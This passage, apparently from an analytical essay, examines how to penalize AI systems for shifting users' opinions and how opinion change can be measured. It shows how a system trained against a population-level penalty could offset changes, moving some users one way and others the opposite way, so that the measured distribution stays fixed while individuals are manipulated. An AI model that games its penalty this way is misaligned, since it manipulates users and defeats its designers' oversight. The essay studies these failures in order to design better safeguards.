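A third statistic, skewness, would detect this case because it measures how lopsided a distribution is, but it would miss a symmetric change. Suppose 960 people end up at exactly 50, with 20 at 0 and 20 at 100. The mean is still 50, the variance 100 and the skewness zero, although the two camps have merged and forty people now hold the most extreme opinions possible. W1 between the old and new distributions is 11.2. The designer could add a fourth statistic for the weight of the tails, but when baseline opinions are spread across the scale, any short list of statistics leaves some changes of shape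 unpenalized.

It isn't obvious whether this last population is more or less polarized than the original. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena that people might call polarization and suggest measures for each. A designer who penalizes variance may not notice that this chooses one of these meanings.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider measuring an AI system's impact by comparing the probability distribution over future worlds if the system is turned on with the distribution if it is not. They suggest comparing features such as means, variances and peaks, but concede that this gives a very reduced picture of what has changed. Their distributions describe possible worlds rather than people, but a summary of a population's opinions loses information in the same way.

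### The whole distribution

W1 has none of these gaps. On a single question, the only changes it leaves entirely unpenalized are swaps like case C. The same is true of any other distance between distributions that is zero only when the two are identical.

Swaps can be very large, though. If all 500 people at 40 traded places with all 500 at 60, everyone would move 20 points and W1 would be zero. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1, where each person's opinion changes sign. People move by 1 on average, half the width of the scale, and the distribution doesn't change.

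They compare this to the US presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, but most western states switched to them while several southern states switched to the Republicans. The comparison is loose because the national vote also changed a good deal, from a narrow win for Kennedy to a landslide for Johnson. It still shows that movements in opposite directions can be hidden in a total.

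Work on side effects contains a close parallel. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for losing empowerment, a measure of its control over its future that depends roughly on how many different states it can reliably reach. They noticed that the penalty would be zero if the agent lost access to one state and gained access to another. For instance, an agent could replace the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and get no penalty when the vase was destroyed. They instead adopted relative reachability, which checks each state separately and counts every loss, much as a per-user sum counts each user's change. A population penalty is more like the empowerment penalty, because changes in different users can offset each other.

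W1 also leaves out part of the movement when an exchange is uneven. Suppose that, in a population of 1,000, 100 people move from 40 to 60 and 80 move from 60 to 40. The average absolute change is 3.6 points, but W1 is only 0.4 because the number of people at 60 has risen by only 20.

### Hidden movement in a simulated recommender

A recommender is unlikely to reverse everyone's opinions, so Lanzetti and colleagues asked whether an ordinary one could produce a similar result without anybody intending it. They kept the opinion rule used by Rossi and colleagues but let opinions and recommendations be any number instead of limiting articles to two sides.

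Their recommender cannot observe users' opinions. After each recommendation it receives a reward, such as a click or time spent on the platform, which is higher the closer the recommendation is to the user's current opinion. It repeats whichever past recommendation earned the highest reward from that user, but every $T$ steps it explores by drawing a new one at random. It keeps the new recommendation if it earns a higher reward and otherwise returns to the old one.

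The mathematics is simplest when the recommender explores only once, at the start. Each user then receives the same random recommendation $u$ forever, and their opinion settles at $kx_0+(1-k)u$. Lanzetti and colleagues work through a case where initial opinions and recommendations both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average squared change per user is

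$$\Delta=2(1-k)^2\sigma^2$$

The final opinions also follow a normal distribution with mean zero, so only the spread can differ. To compare the populations they use W2, a relative of W1 that averages the squares of the distances moved and takes the square root at the end. Its square is therefore the smallest average squared movement that could turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_2^2=\sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{k^2+(1-k)^2}\right)^2$$

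| Share of the final opinion that comes from the starting point ($k$) | Average squared change per user | Squared W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125σ² | 0.044σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 0.086σ² |
| 0.25 | 1.125σ² | 0.044σ² |
| 0 | 2σ² | 0 |

At $k=1$ the recommender has no influence and nothing changes. As $k$ falls, its influence grows and individual change rises steadily, but the distance between the population before and after rises only until $k=0.5$ and then falls back to zero. At $k=0$ every user has replaced their opinion with one drawn at random, yet the distribution of opinions is the same as before.

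The population distance is the same for $k=0.75$ and $k=0.25$, although users change nine times as much by the squared measure when $k=0.25$. The distances match because each final opinion mixes two independent draws from the same distribution, one the user's own and one from the recommender, and we can't tell from the distribution of the mixtures which draw was which.

If $\sigma$ is 10 points, the average absolute change at $k=0.5$ is about 5.6 points and W1 is about 2.3. At $k=0$ the average absolute change is about 11.3 points and W1 is zero.

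All of this depends on recommendations having the same distribution as initial opinions. That might be roughly true of a platform where users write the posts and the recommender samples from all of them, but not of one whose content leans to one side. In another simulation, Lanzetti and colleagues start 5,000 users with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 2 and draw recommendations from around zero. The whole distribution shifts toward the recommendations, so a population penalty would detect the change.

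They then ran a broader set of simulations with initial opinions spread evenly from −2 to 2 and recommendations drawn from a standard normal distribution. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.2, $\beta$ over a range of values, and the exploration interval $T$ from 1 to 21 steps. For each combination, they measured the average absolute change per user and the W1 distance between the initial and final distributions. When $\alpha$ was low, settings with larger individual changes had smaller population changes. This pattern weakened as $\alpha$ increased and eventually disappeared.

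The inverse pattern comes from how often the recommender explores. When it explores at every step, each user sees random recommendations that average out near zero, which pulls opinions toward the middle and makes the distribution much narrower. When it explores rarely, each user's opinion settles near one recommendation. That recommendation differs from user to user, so the population stays spread out even though individual opinions have moved a long way.

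Lanzetti and colleagues divide each plotted value by the largest in its plot, so the plots show the pattern but not the sizes. The model's formulas give the sizes for the two extremes, exploring at every step and exploring only once. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.8$, exploring at every step moves users by about 1.03 on average and changes the population by a W1 of 0.73. Exploring only once moves users about a fifth more (about 1.25) but changes the population about a third as much (a W1 of 0.24).

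If a designer uses W1 as a penalty, the recommender that explores only once has a lower penalty than the other, although it changes users more. It also earns more reward, because each user's opinion ends up matching the recommendation. The task reward and the penalty would therefore both favor the recommender that causes more opinion change that W1 doesn't measure.

That last step is an inference from the model, since Lanzetti and colleagues did not train anything against a penalty. Their users are also simulated, share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and never talk to one another. Real recommenders learn from similar users and use far more information than one reward per item. The researchers acknowledge that the model simplifies both users and recommenders, and that they had little empirical data to test it against. The simulations show that an ordinary feedback loop can move individuals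 a great deal while barely changing the distribution, but they don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

### Canceling one person's change with another's

In the simulations, the individual opinion changes hidden by the population comparison were accidental. But a system trained with a population penalty can reduce that penalty by offsetting changes in some people's opinions with changes in others'. The baseline determines which changes it benefits from canceling.

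Suppose the baseline is the initial distribution, and a court ruling, without any influence from the system, persuades 100 of the 500 people at 40 to move to 60. The population now has 400 people at 40 and 600 at 60, so W1 is 2. The system can bring the penalty back to zero by persuading 100 other people at 60 to move to 40. Under a sum over users with the same baseline, this would raise the penalty from 2 to 4, because each extra person who moves adds to the total. The sum would instead encourage the system to persuade the original 100 to move back.

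*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for this kind of interference. The test removes the task reward, so that the agent's score depends only on the side-effect term. If some course of action then scores better than the default, such as doing nothing, the side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere. In the court example, doing nothing leaves a penalty of 2 and moving 100 people back leaves none, so the incentive exists. If the baseline is the no-system distribution, the incentive disappears, because doing nothing gives a distance of zero and no action can improve on that.

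This argument assumes that the designer knows what would have happened without the system. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere if the person is going to knock it over, and it shouldn't break the vase itself if the person isn't. Comparing the agent's effects with an average of the two possibilities would get both cases wrong. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a scandal will move everyone's opinion up by 10 points. If the designer uses the expected shift of 1 point as the baseline, doing nothing gives a W1 of 9 when the scandal breaks and 1 when it doesn't, and the system can lower the penalty in both cases by moving people. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing with the specific events that would have occurred, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

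Even a perfect no-system baseline doesn't prevent the other form of offsetting, in which the system cancels out its own influence. Suppose the system moves 100 people from 40 to 60 to earn reward. This makes W1 2, but the system can bring it back to 0 by moving 100 others from 60 to 40.

A larger penalty weight doesn't prevent this. Let $g$ be the reward per point for moving the first group up, and let $h$ be the reward the system loses per point by moving the second group down. Moving only the first group changes the score by $g-L$ for each point, so a weight $L$ above $g$ makes it unprofitable. If the two movements cancel exactly, the penalty is zero and the change in score is

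$$g-h$$

The exchange yields a net gain whenever $g$ exceeds $h$, however large the designer makes the penalty weight $L$. The value of $h$ could easily be small if the second group's opinions have little effect on the task. In the aggregator that Rossi and colleagues model, moving opinions in either direction brings more clicks, so $h$ would be negative.

Offsetting is easier under some population penalties than others. If the penalty depends only on the mean, any downward movement cancels an equal upward movement, wherever the people started. W1 is zero only if someone takes each position that another person has left. When 25 people at 40 and 25 at 60 are halfway through changing places, all fifty are at 50 and W1 is 0.5. This temporary increase might discourage a system that moves everyone gradually, but if the system completes one exchange at a time, W1 returns to zero after each one.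 In a population spread across the whole scale, people can trade places with near neighbors, so the distribution hardly changes even partway through.

Krakovna and colleagues tested a single agent with the vase on the conveyor belt. Offsetting occurred under every reachability or attainable-utility penalty that counted absolute differences from an inaction baseline, but never when the penalty compared each step with inaction at that step.

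The stepwise comparison is less useful for a population. It would penalize a system that moved one group this week and another the next, since each movement would change the distribution from the week before. But a recommender acts on all its users at once. If it moves both groups in the same step, the distribution doesn't change, so there is no penalty.

Removing all offsetting would also cause problems, because some of it is useful. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that includes delayed effects counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, and gives it no reason to close the door afterwards. Closing the door is offsetting, but the designer wants it. Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent should undo effects that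 were incidental to the task, but not effects that were part of its objective.

They propose that the task reward could make this distinction by rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it loses reward if it undoes its work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks are never complete and give reward bit by bit. A recommender's task of collecting clicks is one example. They conclude that the problem of offsetting remains unsolved and that designers need a new baseline that permits only desirable offsetting.

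Suppose a chatbot has misled 100 users and moved them from 40 to 60. It could correct its mistake and bring those users back to 40, or it could leave them misled and move 100 other people from 60 to 40. W1 is zero in both cases, so a population penalty doesn't favor the correction. A sum over users does, because it is zero after the correction and 4 after the other response.

### A designer who wants to protect only the distribution

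One could argue that none of this is a defect. People change their minds all the time, and a chatbot that answers questions well will change some of them. A designer may worry only about the outcome of votes, the distance between political camps, or the disappearance of minority views, and a swap affects none of these. Whether a swap wrongs the people who changed their minds is a separate question about harm, and a designer might decide that it doesn't.

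Armstrong and Levinstein provide a framework in which it is reasonable to penalize only changes in the population distribution. Everything an AI system does changes the world, however slightly, so they propose describing worlds by a chosen set of variables. The penalty depends only on changes in these variables, and two worlds in which they all match count as the same. If the variables are the numbers of people who hold each opinion, two people swapping opinions does not count as an impact.

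There is also a practical argument for this. Lindner and colleagues explain that many environments are so sensitive that any action leads to a different state from inaction. A penalty on fine details is then high for any action, so training favors an agent that does nothing. They repeat an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, in which a system that forecasts online sales doesn't need to model each customer because broad totals are enough. Individual opinions may well be this sensitive. A chance conversation can change one person's opinion, but the distribution of opinions across a million people is likely to be much steadier.

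But Armstrong and Levinstein intended to use millions or even billions of varied variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices in Shanghai. They wanted so many that a powerful system could hardly do anything important without disturbing some of them. The distribution of opinion on one question involves far fewer variables, and a system can keep it fixed while changing other things that a designer concerned with politics would care about.

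A penalty on the population distribution can miss a change in the result of an election held in districts. Suppose the 1,000 people live in ten districts of 100. In five districts, 60 people have an opinion of 60 and vote yes, and 40 have an opinion of 40 and vote no. In the other five the numbers are reversed, so each side wins five seats. A system then moves 60 people from 40 to 60 and another 60 from 60 to 40, which leaves nine districts with 45 yes votes each and one with 95. The national vote is still 500 to 500 and W1 is zero, but the no side now wins nine seats instead of five.

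Swaps can also change how opinions on different questions are correlated. Suppose people hold opinions at 40 or 60 on both gun control and immigration, with 250 people in each of the four combinations. Knowing someone's view on one question doesn't help predict their view on the other. The 250 people at 40 on gun control and 60 on immigration then exchange immigration views with the 250 who hold the opposite combination. The distribution on each question is unchanged, but the population is now split into two camps, with 500 people at 40 on both questions and 500 at 60 on both. A designer could detect this by comparing the joint distribution, which records how many people hold each combination of views, instead of each question's distribution separately.

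## Which of the two totals can be measured?

A population penalty does not register when users swap opinions, but its data are much easier to collect. It needs only two distributions of opinion, which an ordinary survey or experiment can supply. A sum over users needs two opinions from each person. If the baseline is what people would have thought without the system, one of those opinions is hypothetical, so nobody can record it.

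### Surveys and panels

Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 people about gun control in January and a different 1,000 in June. It can estimate the changes in the mean and variance, and the W1 distance between the January and June distributions. It can't estimate any individual's change, because nobody answered twice. In the running example, with 500 people at 40 and 500 at 60, the two surveys would look the same, apart from sampling error, whether nobody had moved, 25 pairs had swapped or all 500 pairs had.

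Election results have the same limitation. CSES (2017), an international project that collects post-election surveys, points out that raw results can't show how many people switched parties. In 1979 the political scientist Mogens Pedersen used aggregate results from more than 100 elections to study why votes shift between parties, but he acknowledged that his hypotheses called for data on individuals.

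Two surveys can also differ when nobody has changed their mind. If 100 of a platform's 1,000 users leave, all with a score of 40, and 100 new users with a score of 60 join, W1 is 2 points. To avoid counting this turnover as opinion change, the designer has to survey only people who used the platform throughout.

A panel asks the same people more than once. Researchers can then draw up a turnover table, which for 25 swapped pairs looks like this:

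| | Now at 40 | Now at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Started at 40 | 475 | 25 |
| Started at 60 | 25 | 475 |

The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* calls this table the central concept of panel analysis because it shows both the gross change, here 50 people, and the net change, here zero. Repeated surveys of different people would give only the row and column totals, which are all 500. The British Election Study's *Voter Volatility* (2019) used records of individual voters to show that 43 percent switched between the 2010 and 2015 elections. Asking people once and having them recall their earlier views would be cheaper, but IZA World of Labor's *The need for and use of panel data* warns that faulty recall often distorts the answers.

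A panel therefore provides the data needed to add up a penalty across users, if the baseline is people's starting opinions. The measurements still contain random errors, which make small shifts hard to detect in absolute changes. *Understanding Individual Belief Change*, which uses simulations and case studies of political change, finds that panel data can indicate which kind of process probably produced the answers, but that very narrow conditions must hold for the data to reliably identify who changed.

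A panel also doesn't show how much of the change the system caused. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people in the US to rate statements on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated response and then rate the statements again. This measures each person's change directly, on the same scale as the worked examples. But all six conditions included an AI response, and differed only in how detailed and confident it was. The experiment can therefore compare styles of response, but it can't show how far people would have moved if they had rated the statements twice without reading a response.

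In a surprisingly large number of trials, people moved away from the AI's position, and Wu and colleagues found that they had often misread it. Some of this movement may have come from answering the same question again. The slider also couldn't rest at 50, so an undecided person who chose 49 and then 51 would count as having switched sides.

### What an experiment leaves out

Researchers can isolate the system's effect by randomly assigning people to use it (the treatment arm) or not (the control arm). Because assignment is random, in a large experiment the distribution of opinions in the control arm is roughly what it would have been in the treatment arm without the system. The two arms therefore provide both distributions that a population penalty needs when the baseline is a world without the system.

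Each person has two *potential outcomes*, the opinion they would hold with the system, $Y(1)$, and the opinion they would hold without it, $Y(0)$. The change the system causes in that person is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, but the experiment reveals only one of these opinions. The average effect can still be measured, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two arms' averages. The average absolute change, $|Y(1)-Y(0)|$, can't be calculated this way, and neither can the median effect. *Bounding the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (Firpo and Ridder, 2007) explains that the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences.

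Economists ran into this problem when they evaluated social programs. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a program's mean effect. One exception is a program that affects everyone equally. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), found that effects differ substantially between people and that the standard probability inequalities give little information about how those effects are distributed.

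Firpo and Ridder describe how Heckman and colleagues bound a quantity of interest. They pair each treated outcome with a control outcome, as if both belonged to one person, and calculate the quantity. They repeat this for every possible pairing and keep the smallest and largest results. For example, two control users might score 40 and 60, and two treated users might score the same. Nobody has changed if equal scores are paired, but both people have changed by 20 points if each 40 is paired with a 60. The data fit both pairings equally well. Ten users in each arm can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways.

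Firpo and Ridder note that the two arms of an experiment are enough to judge a program's effect on social welfare, because economists usually want a welfare measure to ignore who receives which outcome. A population penalty also ignores who holds which opinion, so an experiment can measure it.

### How many people switched sides?

The problem is easiest to see when the outcome is yes or no. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a company that tests two versions of a website and finds that half of users click with each version. The new version may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have stopped the half who would have clicked and led the other half to click.

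Suppose support for a policy is 50 percent in both arms. Let $q$ be the share of people who would say yes without the system but no with it. Total support is the same in both arms, so an equal share must have switched from no to yes. Only 50 percent would have said yes without the system, so $q$ can be anything from 0 to 50 percent. If $q$ is 50 percent, everyone has changed sides. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from sampling.

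More generally, if support is $p_0$ without the system and $p_1$ with it, then

$$\max(0,\,p_0-p_1)\ \le\ q\ \le\ \min(p_0,\,1-p_1)$$

The lower limit holds because support can't fall by 3 points, for example, unless at least 3 percent of people switch to no. The upper limit holds because everyone who switches to no would say yes without the system and no with it, so they can't outnumber the people who would say yes without it or the people who would say no with it. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with first deriving these limits, in 2004. In case B, where support rises from 50 to 55 percent, between 0 and 45 percent of people could have switched to no. The share who switched to yes would be 5 points higher than the share who switched to no.

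Kallus uses the formula to bound the fraction of people a change harms. If each person's outcomes with and without the change were independent coin flips, the average effect would be zero but the change would harm a quarter of the population. He concludes that a zero average effect doesn't show that a change is harmless. The exact fraction can be measured only in degenerate cases. For example, if everyone would say yes without the system, every no in the treatment arm is a switch. The same arithmetic applies to switches from yes to no on a political question, though such a switch isn't harmful in itself.

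### W1 is the smallest average change that fits the data

The same reasoning works for opinions on a scale. *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that the possible values of an average that depends on both potential outcomes form an interval. The ends of the interval are the smallest and largest average cost over all ways of pairing the two distributions. If the cost is the absolute change, the smallest average is W1 by definition.

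Suppose the arms are of equal size, and sort the opinions in each as before, with $b_{(k)}$ now from the control arm and $x_{(k)}$ from the treatment arm. Then

$$W_1\ \le\ \text{average } |Y(1)-Y(0)|\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|x_{(k)}-b_{(n+1-k)}\right|$$

The upper limit comes from pairing the highest opinion in one arm with the lowest in the other, and so on. If both arms look like the starting population of the running example, the average change lies somewhere between 0 and 20 points. The range is about as wide in the other three cases:

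| | Smallest possible average change (W1) | Actual average change | Largest possible average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all up 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| B: 50 move over | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| C: 25 pairs swap | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| D: halves move apart | 1 | 1 | 21 |

A high W1 is therefore solid evidence of individual change, but a low W1 is weak evidence that people stayed put.

Penalizing the upper limit would avoid undercounting, but training would then favor a system that erased all disagreement over one that left people alone. A system that changed nobody's opinion would get a penalty of 20. If it moved everyone to 50, each person would have changed by exactly 10 points whatever the pairing, and the penalty would fall to 10.

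### Narrowing the range

Facts about users from before the experiment, called covariates, can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose the system has opposite effects on the younger and older halves of the population.

| | Support without the system | Support with it | Possible share switching to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 10% | 30% | 0–10% |
| Older half | 90% | 70% | 20–30% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 10–20% |

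Without the ages, the share for everyone could have been anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. Applying the formula within each half and averaging the results narrows the range to 10 to 20 percent.

Kallus proves that averaging over groups in this way gives the tightest limits the data allow. In a simulation, the range for the harmed fraction shrank from 0–50 percent to a single value of 25 percent as the covariates became better predictors of the outcome. Real covariates narrow the range less. Kallus also analyzed an experiment that offered unemployed people in France job counseling from either a public or a private provider. Moving everyone from private to public counseling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without covariates, the data were compatible with the move harming nobody. With covariates, the lower limit on the harmed fraction was above zero,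 so some people would have found work with private counseling but not with public counseling, though the analysis can't identify them.

Covariates can also reveal that two groups have swapped positions. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one group's outcomes move from around −1 to around 1 while another group's move the opposite way. The two arms look identical when the groups are pooled, so the smallest possible average squared change is 0. When the analysis takes the groups into account, that minimum rises to 4, the square of the two-unit move that everyone made.

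For opinions, the most useful covariate is probably what the person thought before the experiment. Suppose 5 percent of the people in the control arm who started at 40 end at 60, and 5 percent of those who started at 60 end at 40. In the treatment arm, both figures are 10 percent. Both arms still end with half the people at each position, so W1 is 0 and the range is again 0 to 20 points.

Knowing people's starting opinions narrows the range for the average change to between 1 and 3 points. If the 5 percent who would have crossed anyway are all among the 10 percent who cross with the system, the system changed the final opinion of 5 percent of people. At 20 points each, that is an average change of 1 point. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the system made 10 percent cross and kept another 5 percent from crossing, so it changed the final opinion of 15 percent, an average of 3 points.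 If nobody in the control arm had moved, the range would have narrowed to a single value.

The best practical design is a panel inside an experiment. It works well for opinions that rarely change by themselves, but less well when people often change their minds or answer carelessly, because both widen the range.

Detailed covariates are harder to use than age groups, because few users share exactly the same values. Lin and colleagues therefore let the analysis pair people whose values differ, with a penalty that increases with the difference. With a penalty of zero, the result is the same as without covariates, and as the penalty rises, the result approaches the tightest limit. In theory, every setting in between also gives a valid limit, although estimates from a finite sample still have sampling error. Data on people who chose for themselves whether to use the system may provide further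 information. Sakaguchi (2025) derives the limits that such data allow in combination with an experiment.

The remaining option is to assume something about how people respond. When Clements and colleagues analyzed the earnings and employment of women in a training program, they got plausible results only by assuming that those who would do well without the program would also tend to do well with it. For opinions, the strongest version of this assumption is that the system never changes the order of users along the scale. The sorted pairing is then the true one, and W1 equals the average individual change. But this assumption rules out swaps, which are the changes W1 can't detect.

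### Inferring opinions from clicks

So far we have assumed that people report their opinions. A platform has far more data on clicks than on reported opinions, but to infer opinions from clicks it needs a choice model, like the one Carroll and colleagues assumed.

Suppose a user's share of clicks on articles in favor of a policy rises from 50 to 55 percent. If the click share equals the opinion, the opinion has also moved from 50 to 55. If clicks respond half as strongly to opinion, because headlines and habit matter too, the opinion has moved from 50 to 60. The designer can't tell from clicks alone which model is right. Switching from the first model to the second doubles both W1 and the average absolute change. If the error were the same for everyone, the designer could correct it by changing the penalty weight β. If some people's clicks follow their opinions more closely than others' do,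 no single weight will correct it.

Clicks can also change when opinions don't. People consume more of whatever a platform displays prominently, so Hardt and colleagues propose using the effect of an item's position on the page to put a lower limit on the platform's performative power. This is a sensible way to measure power over what people watch or read, but using it to measure opinion change would mean counting the effect of every reordering of the page as persuasion.

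### When the system reaches the control group

An experiment estimates what would happen without the system only if the system doesn't affect the control group. Kallus assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and *Alternative approaches to evaluation in empirical microeconomics* lists the need for a completely unaffected control group among the main limitations of experiments. This need is hard to meet when studying opinions, because people talk about them, and users may pass the system's influence on to the control group.

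Suppose a chatbot moves its users up by 4 points, and conversations with those users move the control group up by 1 point. The experiment then shows a difference of 3 points. If everyone used the chatbot, the effect might be larger than 4 points, because users would also influence each other more.

W1 can also be too large. If treated users move up by 1 point and their arguments irritate the control group into moving down by 1 point, W1 between the two groups is 2. The treated users have moved by only 1, so W1 is no longer a lower limit on how far the system moved them.

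Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing whole towns or groups of friends, so that most conversations are between people in the same arm of the study. This makes the estimates less precise, since 1,000 people in twenty towns provide only twenty independent assignments. Once almost everybody uses a system, researchers may be unable to find an unaffected group.

### Keeping records of political views

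A per-user penalty requires storing at least two records of each user's political opinions, linked to the same account. A leak would reveal what each user thinks and how easily the system changed their mind, which would help anyone trying to manipulate them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as a special category of data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent.

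A population penalty can work from anonymous surveys, which lowers the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. If a platform publishes a group's exact average opinion before and after one person joins, anyone who knows the group's size can calculate that person's opinion. Using covariates to narrow the range for individual change increases this risk, because dividing users by age, town and earlier opinion leaves some groups with only a few members.

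Survey researchers have a partial remedy called *randomized response*. Suppose a user's phone sends the true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A single answer reveals little, but the designer can still recover the total. For example, if true support is 60 percent, reported support will be 55 percent.

Individual change is harder to measure. If the phone randomizes afresh each time, 37.5 percent of users will send two different answers even if nobody has changed their mind. If 5 percent have switched, 38.75 percent will send different answers. Because the designer knows the randomization rule, they can still estimate the average rate of switching from a large enough panel. But they must link each user's two answers to one account, and those answers are only weak evidence of whether that particular user has changed.

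### What each penalty needs

| Penalty | Data needed | What stays unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance or W1, compared with the start | Repeated surveys; different people will do | How much the system caused; individual moves that cancel out |
| Mean, variance or W1, compared with no system | Randomized experiment with an unaffected control group | Individual moves that cancel out |
| Summed per-user change, compared with the start | Panel with linked answers and a known level of random error | How much the system caused |
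| Summed per-user change, compared with no system | Randomized experiment with an unaffected control group, ideally with each person's earlier opinion | The exact total, except in special cases; the data give only a range |

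## Do AI systems change opinions in these ways?

Most experiments on AI and opinion compare the average opinion of people who used a system with that of people who didn't. This comparison detects aligned shifts, but it often misses opposed shifts (some people up, others down) and can't detect turnover, in which people swap opinions, leaving the overall distribution the same. If published studies report mostly aligned shifts, that may be partly because most used a design that detects them.

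The studies also differ in what they measured. Some recorded people's opinions, some recorded only a language model's text, and some ran computer simulations of opinions.

### What language models do to other people's posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how an "Improve my post" button affects the opinions in users' posts. They gave human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and the death penalty, to nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). In one task they asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post, and in the other to improve an existing post. They instructed the models to keep the voice and meaning of the original.

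The researchers built five classifiers per topic. Each one compares a text with typical examples from both sides and outputs its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text is in favor. The text's opinion score is the weighted average of the five, and the bias of an edit is the score after it minus the score before. One post about feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97 after editing. A score can rise just because clearer wording makes the classifiers more confident that the text is in favor. But clearer wording should also lower the scores of posts that are against, so it doesn't easily explain a lean in one direction.

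Tsirtsis and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts on six topics, it moved them toward "in favor" on five and toward "against" on atheism. Models from the other families mostly moved posts in the same directions, with a few exceptions where the bias was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest this may be because the models were trained on much the same internet text. If so, competition between companies gives little protection, because a user who switches to another company's model gets a similar nudge.

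A model's edits also tended to go in the same direction as the opinion it gives when asked directly, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive view but edited posts in the opposite direction. An auditor who only asks a model for its opinions could therefore get the direction of its edits wrong.

The main analysis leaves out edits that carried a post across the midpoint, on the grounds that few users would publish a post that contradicts them. One such edit turned a post with a "climate change hoax" hashtag into a call for climate action. These flips are worth a separate look, because they show movement in both directions. For one of the larger models, Qwen3-32B, the rates on five topics were:

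| Topic | Posts or arguments in favor that became against | Posts or arguments against that became in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 1.1% | 35.7% |
| Gun control | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| Death penalty | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| School uniforms | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Cloning | 4.1% | 4.0% |

On the first three topics, nearly all the flips go one way, but on cloning they almost cancel out. If equal numbers of texts start on each side of the cloning question, about 4 percent of each group swaps sides and the overall split hardly changes. Some of these flips are probably classifier errors, which would produce a similar pattern.

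These findings concern only text. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't ask anyone for an opinion or test how often people accept the edits. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines the next step, whether readers form a different impression of a writer's opinions when AI has helped with the text.

### From edited posts to opinions in a network

To estimate the effect on opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a model in which people update their views after reading each other's posts:

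$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big)$$

Person $i$'s next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the person's stubbornness, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of their attention that goes to person $j$. The function $f$ is the AI edit, so readers see $f(x_j)$ where person $j$ really thinks $x_j$. In the simplest version,

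$$f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$$

which pulls every post a little way toward a fixed position $\nu$. The pull is stronger when $m$ is smaller.

The *one-off bias* is the average change in people's original opinions if the AI edited each of them once. The eventual change can be larger, because each edited post moves its readers and the AI then edits their posts as well. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, Tsirtsis and colleagues show that

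$$\text{shift in the average}=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}\times\text{one-off bias}$$

Suppose the average opinion is 40, the edits pull toward 80, $m$ is 0.9 and the stubbornness $\lambda$ is 0.3. The one-off bias is a tenth of the 40-point gap, or 4 points. The network multiplies this by 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the average rises by about 7.6 points. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 instead, the factor is 0.625 and the average rises by only 2.5 points, less than the one-off bias. Whether the network amplifies or dampens the bias depends on how firmly people hold to their first opinion, which can't be determined from the edited posts.

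Even this simple edit can shift opinions in opposite directions. If it pulls opinions toward 50 and the population is split between a camp at 40 and a camp at 60, the average doesn't move. But if each camp listens mainly to its own members, the edits draw both camps toward the middle.

The researchers then simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using an edit function estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60 percent of users had the model edit their posts on abortion, the maximum shift in the long-run average, across many settings, was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 is possible only if $\lambda$ is about 0.1 or lower, which means people give other people's posts about nine times as much weight as their own original view.

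In some of the simulations, individual opinions kept changing after the average had settled. This happened on the Twitter and Google Plus networks but not on the Facebook one, and it didn't happen on any of the three when users were stubborn enough. A penalty that compared the average with the previous week's would then be close to zero, while a penalty that added up each user's changes would not. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues tracked the largest change in any one person, so the continued change could have come from only a few users.

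### Experiments that push everyone the same way

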